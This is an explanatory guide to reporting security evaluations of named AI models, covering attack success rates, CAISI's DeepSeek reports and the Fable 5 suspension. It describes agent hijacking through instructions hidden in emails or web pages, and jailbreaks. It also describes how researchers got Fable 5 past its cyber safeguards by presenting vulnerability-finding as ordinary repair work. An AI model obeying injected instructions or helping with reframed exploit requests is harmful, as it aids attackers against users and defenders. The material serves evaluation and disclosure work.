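# How to report security evaluations of named commercial AI models

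## What a security evaluation of a named AI model measures

A security evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do for an attacker, or how well the model and the protections around it withstand one. Evaluators often publish the results about a named model, a commercial product identified by developer, name and version. By early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the public results page of the AI security firm Gray Swan, held reports on 78 models. One of its scores is the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past a model's protections. Such a figure is narrower than a verdict on the product, though buyers, journalists and officials can easily read it as one. How narrow it is depends on how the evaluators built the test.

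### Helping an attacker and being open to attack

Some security evaluations measure whether a model can help an attacker, for instance by finding flaws in software. Evaluators give the model a task and some tools and see how far it gets. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards agency NIST, says agent evaluations test whether a model can use tools over many steps to solve problems such as debugging software or uncovering security vulnerabilities. A high score is evidence of skill that people who defend networks can also use.

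The other question is whether someone can attack the model itself, or put it to a use that its developer forbids. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get past the model's safeguards against misuse. Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf with tools such as email. The attacker hides instructions in a message or web page, and the agent reads them and carries them out. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to the fact that agents receive the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one input. CAISI tested for it with AgentDojo, a framework that researchers at ETH Zurich developed. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task" hidden in the data. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

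How easily a model can be jailbroken does not determine how much it can help an attacker. A weak model may comply with every jailbreak and still offer a criminal nothing that a search engine would not, while a highly capable model may have safeguards that no tester has yet broken. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a jailbreak rating that takes both into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft grades a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria, and the grade for capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets a zero for gain, however reliably it works. A three means that the jailbroken model is about as capable in a cyberattack as one running without safeguards.

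### From prompt to percentage

A hypothetical test shows where a published figure comes from. A developer sells Model X, version 2.1, through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. An evaluator wants to know how often a user could get the model to help with phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. She writes 200 requests for this help and rewrites each one using the same published jailbreak.

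Her test harness is the software around the model in a test. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), controls settings such as the maximum answer length, submits each request once and stores the response. If she were testing an agent, the harness would also supply the tools, the simulated environment and a limit on time or cost.

The developer first runs each request through a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. The classifier blocks 90 of the 200 requests. The other 110 reach the model, which was trained to refuse harmful requests and refuses 65 of them. The model begins to answer the remaining 45, but a second classifier stops 10 of those answers, so the evaluator receives 35.

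The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, now decides which answers count as successes. In this example, the judge is a language model, and its written marking scheme counts an answer if it contains a message that a criminal could send unchanged. The judge passes 30 answers and rejects five as too vague. A human reviewer reads all 35 and agrees with the judge on 33. The evaluator divides 30 by 200 and publishes a success rate of 15%.

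She could have divided by the 110 requests that reached the model and published 27%. A stricter marking scheme would have lowered the figure without any change in the model. The 90 blocked requests don't show how the model would have answered them. The 15% describes the whole system under test, which consists of the model version, settings, access route and active safeguards.

### Three systems behind one product name

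An evaluation run through the developer's API tests the model together with the classifiers and account checks the developer is using at the time. The results are evidence of what a paying customer, honest or not, can get out of the product. The developer can change these safeguards at any time, so the report should give the test date.

A model with its safeguards switched off is a different system from the one the public can buy. Developers sometimes give selected evaluators a version without classifiers, or without trained refusals, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Testing that version can estimate how much help an attacker would get if every protection failed, but not how often the protections fail.

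A third case is a model run from downloaded weights, the numbers it learned in training, which some developers publish for anyone to use. A downloaded copy includes the model's trained refusals but not the classifiers, which run on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. A copy may also perform worse than the original, for example because its operator stores the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation).

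*Best Practice* (2026) is a joint document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, to justify that choice, and to name the provider that served the model, since two providers can offer the same model with "materially different capabilities". The document deals mainly with automated capability tests and does not cover the testing of safeguards.

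Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) compares different kinds of systems in one table. The company's safety index, launched on 1 December 2026, scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis discloses this and explains that the test should simulate what a motivated actor would meet. The choice is sound for that purpose, because such an actor can run an open-weight model without classifiers. But a gap between a proprietary and an open-weight model in the table does not show that one developer trained its model to refuse better than the other did, because part of the gap may come from classifiers that only one of the two had.

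Even within a single access route, a product name can be too vague. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in every paper. One of the five most common was "model ambiguity", where one name covers several snapshots or quantisation levels and readers cannot tell which of them the researchers tested. To avoid this, the paper recommends giving the exact snapshot, for example by endpoint version or access date. Another of the five was the "surrogate fallacy", which means drawing conclusions about one model from tests on a different one.

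### The attack success rate

Model X's 15% is an attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In a notation close to theirs, for one try per request:

**ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L( τ(Pᵢ); φ ), Pᵢ )**, summed over i = 1 to n

Here Pᵢ is a harmful request, τ is the jailbreak's way of rewriting it, L is the target system, and φ represents the system's settings. The judge, J, scores the response against the original request as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Five requests scored 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 give an ASR of 2/5, or 40%. Model X's scores were 30 ones and 170 zeros, so its ASR was 30/200, or 15%.

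If an attacker can make k independent tries at a request, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If every request to Model X had the same 15% chance per try, ten tries would raise the success rate to about 80%. The rise is usually smaller because real requests differ and some hardly ever succeed, but it can still be large. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25.

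The unit of counting matters just as much, since the same event can produce very different headline figures. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants broke through a model's protections in 2.8% of attempts, with each user message counted as an attempt. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once.

A judge's mistakes need not cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate (ASR) equals TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs more towards leniency with one system's answers, the measured rates are 46% and 60%, and a reader would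 wrongly conclude that one system is safer. To rank models, an evaluator therefore has to check the judge's error rates separately for each model, not just its overall accuracy.

### Rewriting "Model X is unsafe"

Suppose the evaluator's press release reads "Model X is unsafe." That is an editorial claim, a statement of blame, motive, rank or advice that goes beyond what the test measured. Her results support this instead:

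> In November 2026 we sent 200 requests for phishing help to Model X 2.1 through the developer's API, with its default safeguards on. We tried one published jailbreak once on each request, and the model gave usable help for 30 of them (15%; 95% confidence interval 11% to 21%). A language model judged the answers, and a human reviewer who checked them disagreed with two of its judgments. We did not test other harmful requests, other jailbreaks, repeated tries or later versions.

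The dates, version, access route and list of omissions form the report's scope statement, which defines the systems and conditions a finding covers. The report includes the interval because the 200 requests are a sample, and another 200 of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure.

The work of Chouldechova and colleagues helps explain what went wrong in the short version. "Thirty of 200 requests succeeded" is a descriptive claim that can be verified from the records. "About 15% of similar requests would succeed" is an inferential claim, which holds only if the 200 requests fairly represent the wider set. "Unsafe" is an evaluative claim, which needs a further argument, not provided by the test, that this rate captures what people mean by safety.

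Careful wording can sometimes bury serious findings, but an evaluator can state them directly without going beyond her evidence. If the developer's own policy forbids phishing help, she can write that the safeguards failed to enforce the policy in 15% of attempts. If she published a maximum failure rate of 5% before the test, she can write that Model X exceeded it. To write that the developer neglected safety, she would need evidence about the developer's conduct, which testing the model cannot provide.

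### The Canadian guidance on what to share

The Canadian AI Safety Institute sits within the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, or ISED. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out what a published evaluation should contain, whoever wrote it. Its proposals are voluntary, and openness is the default. Applied to the invented test, the minimum looks like this:

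| What ISED proposes | What the report on Model X would give |
|---|---|
| Purpose and context of use | A test of safeguards against a malicious user with API access and one known jailbreak |
| Method | How the evaluator chose the 200 requests, and in which language; how she calculated the rate; the judge model's version, prompt and marking scheme; the extent of human checking |
| Configuration | Version 2.1, access route, dates, system prompt, settings, safeguards on |
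| Uncertainty and limits | The interval of 11% to 21%, the two disputed answers, the conditions left untested |
| Conflicts of interest | Any tie between the evaluator and the developer |

ISED gives a worked example of uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an overlapping interval, so there may be no statistical reason to prefer it. Many published rankings depend on gaps of that size.

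ISED also lists what evaluators should consider withholding: datasets with dangerous content, attack details that would help malicious users, and test questions that could leak into later models' training data and make the test unreliable. Evaluators give the public enough detail to understand the result, and can give trusted bodies such as governments more under suitable controls. The developer may need the full details to fix the flaw, which leads to coordinated disclosure, where the evaluator tells the developer privately and they agree when to publish. If evaluators withhold a dataset, they can describe how they built and validated it and add harmless synthetic examples. This helps, but outsiders still cannot repeat the test and have to rely more on the evaluator's record and independence.

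A US counterpart, NIST AI 800-2, is at an earlier stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), CAISI invited comments on a draft of these voluntary practices, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but CAISI also sought comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

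### Who publishes evaluations, and why

Governments test models to inform policy and their own purchasing. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation in federal procurement, and it partners with leading US AI organisations. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, in April 2026. A government evaluator can have a national stake in how a foreign product compares with domestic ones, even when it sells nothing.

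Nonprofits have no product to protect, but they often have a policy to advance, and they depend on attention and donations. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models and presents a minimum standard that FAR.AI wants developers to meet. Security firms have a commercial incentive, since weaknesses in well-known models create demand for protection. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy alongside its results. Its list of tested systems also includes a variant of the Nemotron model that bears Gray Swan's own Cygnet label. Readers should be able to find this kind of tie next to the score.

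Developers gain when a rival's model scores badly, and they can influence a test without running it. Artificial Analysis released its index alongside a risk taxonomy it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build models. A company that helps decide which risks count has some influence over which products look risky, though the two companies' involvement does not make the taxonomy wrong.

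Developers know their systems best and have the most to lose from a bad result. They decide which outsiders may test a model before release or with its safeguards off, and on what terms. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission for the next test has a reason to soften the current report. The report should therefore state who granted access, who paid, and whether the developer could review the text or delay its publication.

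## The US government's reports on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open-weight model R1 had startled the technology industry that January. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, to compare R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI described its methods in a full technical report, and its parent agency, NIST, announced the results in a press release titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Much of the press coverage followed the release, and some of it repeated the release's wording.

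### The security findings in absolute terms

The first of the release's two main security findings concerns agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI identified as DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

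A ratio of 12 could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1.2% or from 8% to 96%, and a buyer would treat those cases very differently. NIST's release gave no underlying rates for hijacking, but news accounts of the full report give some for particular attacks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that agents built on the original R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model did so in none.

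NIST did print the rates for its second finding, which concerns jailbreaking. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

| Test | DeepSeek model | US comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average over attacks | R1-0528: 12 times the US rate | Rate not in the release | NIST |
| Hijacking, two-factor codes | R1: 37% | US models: 4% | Ticong |
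| Hijacking, phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading US model: 0% | Daily Security Review |
| Jailbreaking, one common technique | R1-0528: 94% | US reference models: 8% | NIST |

Ticong also gives ranges for jailbreaking, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for US models. NIST's 94% for DeepSeek falls outside that range, so the range either comes from a different breakdown of the results or contains an error. The gap is very large in both sets of figures. If the true rates were equal, the judge would have to be wrong about at least 43% of the answers from either DeepSeek or the US models to produce NIST's 94% and 8%.

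CAISI was fair to DeepSeek in using the company's most secure model, R1-0528, for the headline security comparisons. But the performance figures in the release come from V3.1, so a developer who picks V3.1 for its performance gets a less secure model than the security figures suggest.

A finding about political content has the same problem with ratios. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. In Ticong's account, V3.1 echoed them in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, against 2% to 3% for the US models. For someone who uses only English, the ratio is closer to two.

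### How CAISI ran the models

Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights rather than through the vendors' APIs. That is possible for the three DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, so CAISI almost certainly reached those through the developers' servers. Any classifiers running there could have stopped some of the jailbreaks, while the DeepSeek models had only their trained refusals. NIST did not list the active safeguards in the release, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 94% and 8% comes from training and how much from classifiers. CAISI was more explicit in its later assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, where it stated that the closed US models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled.

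Testing downloaded weights is the right choice for developers who want to build on DeepSeek's models and, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, keep control of their data. The results are much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own app, which may have filters that the weights lack. The app also sends users' prompts to servers in China, and neither the hijacking nor the jailbreaking test measures that risk.

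### Choosing the comparison models

NIST described the US models in the hijacking test as "evaluated U.S. frontier models" and those in the jailbreaking test as "U.S. reference models", without naming the models in either group. For performance, it compared DeepSeek's best model with the best US model. Policymakers can use this comparison to see how far apart the two countries' leading developers are. It does not help a hospital that wants to run a model on its own servers, because the hospital cannot download GPT-5 and would have to compare V3.1 with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

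That comparison produces quite different results. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, CAISI published scores on eight capability benchmarks for DeepSeek's models and three of the US models. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six, including software engineering (54.8% against 42.6%), and lost to it on the two cyber benchmarks. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight, though one lead was only half a percentage point.

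The hospital would need the same breakdown for security. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, then an open-weight US model resisted the jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's did, and open weights cannot explain the gap. If the range covers only proprietary models, open weights could still explain it. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by deciding whose choice the report should inform, testing the alternatives that person has, and reporting each model's score separately.

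Cost comparisons depend even more on the choice of model. NIST reported that one US model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. According to iHLS, a security news site, CAISI paired models by performance tier. That is a sensible way to choose, but NIST put the finding under a heading about "comparable U.S. models", in the plural. An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC objects that CAISI used API prices, although users can run DeepSeek's models themselves, and that it left out newer DeepSeek versions whose API prices were less than half as high. People who run the model themselves still pay for hardware and power, so the first objection means only that the 35% figure does not apply to them.

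### From the technical report to the press release

In the full report, CAISI called the results preliminary and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. CAISI also wrote that including certain models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general".

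None of this appears in the release. Its second paragraph is a statement by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". Readers saw this claim of superiority before any figures, and had to open the technical report to learn that CAISI disclaimed it.

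The release mixes measurements, inferences and editorial claims:

| Wording in the release | Kind of claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 "responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests" | Measurement | One jailbreaking technique and CAISI's set of requests |
| DeepSeek models are "far more susceptible to agent hijacking attacks" | Inference | Simulated attacks on three versions, extended to DeepSeek's models in general |
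| DeepSeek R1's release "has driven adoption of PRC models" | Inference about a cause | A rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025 |
| "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | Editorial claim (rank) | Tests of models from two US companies and one Chinese company |
| "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | Editorial claim (advice) | The same tests, which included no developer from any third country |

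The hijacking claim is well supported and needs only its rates and conditions. Using the figures from the news accounts, NIST could have written:

> We hid malicious instructions in data that AI agents read in a simulated environment. Agents built on DeepSeek R1 tried to send login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models. Agents built on DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of tests, while those built on the leading US model sent none. We ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights and did not test its app or API. Agents with other tools or protections may give different results.

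"American AI dominates" needs a more thorough rewrite, because the scores support a lead for one US model and a mixed result for the others:

> GPT-5 scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight capability benchmarks listed here. V3.1 scored higher than OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on six of them and higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on three.

The second version is duller, and a cabinet secretary would probably not put his name to it. He could still argue for buying American models in a separate statement, where readers would attribute the argument to him.

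Journalists attributed the release's language to the report itself. MeriTalk's headline presented Lutnick's phrase as something the report "finds". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the term "adversary AI" to the report and opened by saying that Chinese models lag behind American ones, although CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer. MeriTalk also changed a price comparison, writing that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable US model. If the US model costs 35% less, DeepSeek's costs about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). An evaluator can prevent that mistake by printing both prices.

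### Arguments about the framing

One argument in favour of the release is that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, so CAISI did not choose the national comparison itself. Its assignment also includes security vulnerabilities that arise from the use of "adversaries' AI systems". Another argument is that downloads were rising quickly, and a blunt public warning could reach the many people building on DeepSeek's models who would never read a technical report. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) similarly argued that CAISI's research on DeepSeek helps developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

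His phrase also shows how a blunt warning can mislead. CAISI tested the security of models that anyone can run on a server in the United States, but a reader who hears "Chinese platforms" will probably think of DeepSeek's app. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who took the evaluation as confirmation that "PRC models are easier to subvert", which again extends results for one company to a whole country.

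Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, attacked the evaluation as a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025). He mainly objects that NIST blurred three situations: using DeepSeek's app or API, running the weights on one's own machine, and using a copy hosted by a third party. He stresses that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. This matters because someone skimming the release could read that agents "exfiltrated user login credentials" and conclude that DeepSeek steals passwords, when an outside attacker's instructions caused the theft in the test.

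But Hartford's remedy does not deal with hijacking. He suggests running the weights locally and watching the network traffic, which will show that the model sends nothing. This works for a model that only answers questions, but an agent with access to an email account can send messages wherever it runs, and a hidden instruction can make it send the wrong ones. Hartford concedes that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned US ones. He advises developers to test any model and add their own filters, which is close to what a careful security report would advise.

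Some of his other objections are weaker. He says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the four US models was gpt-oss, which is open. He is right that Llama and Mistral were missing. He calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. He describes the cost finding as a claim about cost per token, whereas NIST compared the cost of reaching similar performance. He also says that, in his opinion, the report exists to protect American companies. Lutnick's statement is some evidence for this, since it ties the evaluation to continued US leadership in AI, but such a motive would not make the benchmark scores less accurate.

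His objection to private benchmarks is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot repeat a test without seeing the questions. But private questions are less likely to leak into training data, and the next DeepSeek report relied heavily on this argument.

### The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, a week after the model's launch. The announcement contains no statement from a politician, and it describes the configuration and method on the same page as the findings. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup for mistakes by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. It also reported the agent software and token budgets it used for agent tasks, and warned that its scores on a common software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators',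 probably because of such choices. The GPQA check is useful, but a question-and-answer test cannot reveal a fault in the agent setup.

CAISI's main finding was that V4 lagged the frontier by about eight months. It reached this figure with a method inspired by item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who take exams of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

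**pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)**, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted both values to the results and converted ability into a score where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 1260, would succeed about 93% of the time.

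DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with US models that were about two months old, while CAISI's overall estimate put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 did well on several public benchmarks and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It fell behind on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, on CAISI's cyber benchmark, and on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4 solved 44% of PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

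One explanation is that V4's training suited the public tests better than real work. Another is that the private tests demand different skills, in which V4 is weaker. CAISI's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The overall result also depends on how CAISI weighted the domains. It gave equal weight to five, and V4's results in two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, each came from a single benchmark. CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

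CAISI said it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance and had not picked tests for their results. This answers a serious suspicion about any government comparison, though CAISI gave no date for the commitment. The commitment also doesn't cover which results to display. One chart shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported beside those from CAISI's suite on which V4 lags, so CAISI selected the second group by result. The same page has the full table, including the benchmarks on which V4 wins.

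CAISI's cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Publishing the selection rule is a clear improvement on the 2025 release, but the rule is open to challenge. CAISI did not define "significantly", and a model with expensive tokens can still be cheap to run if it needs few of them. CAISI also counted costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

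CAISI used DeepSeek's list prices. According to Hexaware's *The Closing Window* (2026), a blog post by an IT services company, DeepSeek was selling V4 at a 75% discount until the end of May. If the discount applied to every kind of token, V4 would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks, because its worst result would fall from 1.41 times GPT-5.4 mini's cost to about 0.35 times. CAISI's heading still had the same fault as NIST's in 2025, this time to DeepSeek's benefit. CAISI wrote that V4 costs less than "other models of similar capability" after comparing it with only one. A heading limited to what CAISI tested would be "DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks at list prices".

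CAISI reported no hijacking or jailbreaking results for V4. The "12 times" and 94% figures are for R1-0528 and should not be quoted as results for the newer model. CAISI later restated the hijacking finding more modestly, writing that the DeepSeek models it had evaluated "remain more vulnerable than leading U.S. models".

Outsiders can now rerun the public benchmarks with V4's weights and CAISI's stated settings, but they have to trust CAISI's scoring of PortBench, which they cannot rerun. CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench and of its statistical method. An independent group with confidential access could check the private results without leaking the tasks.

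CAISI can be this open only if it is allowed to publish. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit. After reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop releasing its findings, Budd wrote his letter asking the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". In July, CAISI (2026) still released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment includes a section on its scope and sources and a caution that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

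## The Claude Fable 5 suspension

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek led mainly to headlines, but in June 2026 a security finding about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model. Customers everywhere lost access for almost three weeks. The public never saw the finding. In the argument that followed, people often treated as one three claims that each need different evidence: that researchers got past a safeguard, that this gave attackers something new, and that Anthropic should withdraw the model.

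### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, because it considered models of this class too good at hacking for general release. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, sold access to Fable 5 and described Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers.

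Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. At their suggestion, he also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This account relies on unnamed sources. In *The Once and Future Fable 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to a conflicting Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader worries about AI.

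On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export-control directive that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a software developer, was querying Fable 5 with a script about once a minute and recorded the cut-off at 9:59 p.m. Washington time (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

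Two weeks later Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the technique Amazon had reported.

### The accounts of Amazon and the government

Amazon has not published its report. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who told Axios that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose from a suspension. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but the researchers could still have misinterpreted their results.

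In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post on X, which he said reflected what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw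 the model, and he refused. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat, but an official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. Whether Anthropic was negligent depends on what officials told it and when.

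Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for that chronology in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability. The government has not published those evaluations or CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

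| Claim | Main evidence | Who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers got past a safeguard | Amazon's report | Amazon, Anthropic, government officials and at least one outside expert |
| The bypass gave attackers something new | Against the claim: Anthropic's tests of eight other models | Anthropic, which published only a summary |
| Anthropic should withdraw the model | The government's assessment of the national-security risk | Government officials |

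### The bypass

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

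Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. Anthropic took a similar position at first, telling officials that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June, however, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a "reported bypass", though a minor one.

Whether the word fits depends on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. After the restoration, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories. Fable 5 should help with benign work, such as repairing simple or already known flaws. Finding flaws that other tools can find is "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic blocks much of it so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It aims to block both prohibited uses, such as writing malware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a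 flaw).

Most of what Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers falls into the two milder categories. The exception is one piece of code that, by Anthropic's account, demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, yet it described everything the technique got the model to do as routine defensive work. That may be right, since running code that triggers a flaw is also a way to check that a repair works, but an outsider would have to see the code to judge.

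Moussouris is well qualified to judge it. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison. Still, the company under scrutiny chose her, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. GeekWire reports that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, also described its contents to the Wall Street Journal, so he may have read it too.

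Other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues had not read the report. Their signatures are evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but not of what Amazon found.

Even Anthropic was unsure at first whether it had the right document. On the evening of the directive, it wrote that it had reviewed "the report". A comparison of Willison's copy with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* shows that Anthropic later changed this to a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive. The second wording is better because it makes clear that the link between the report and the directive is an inference.

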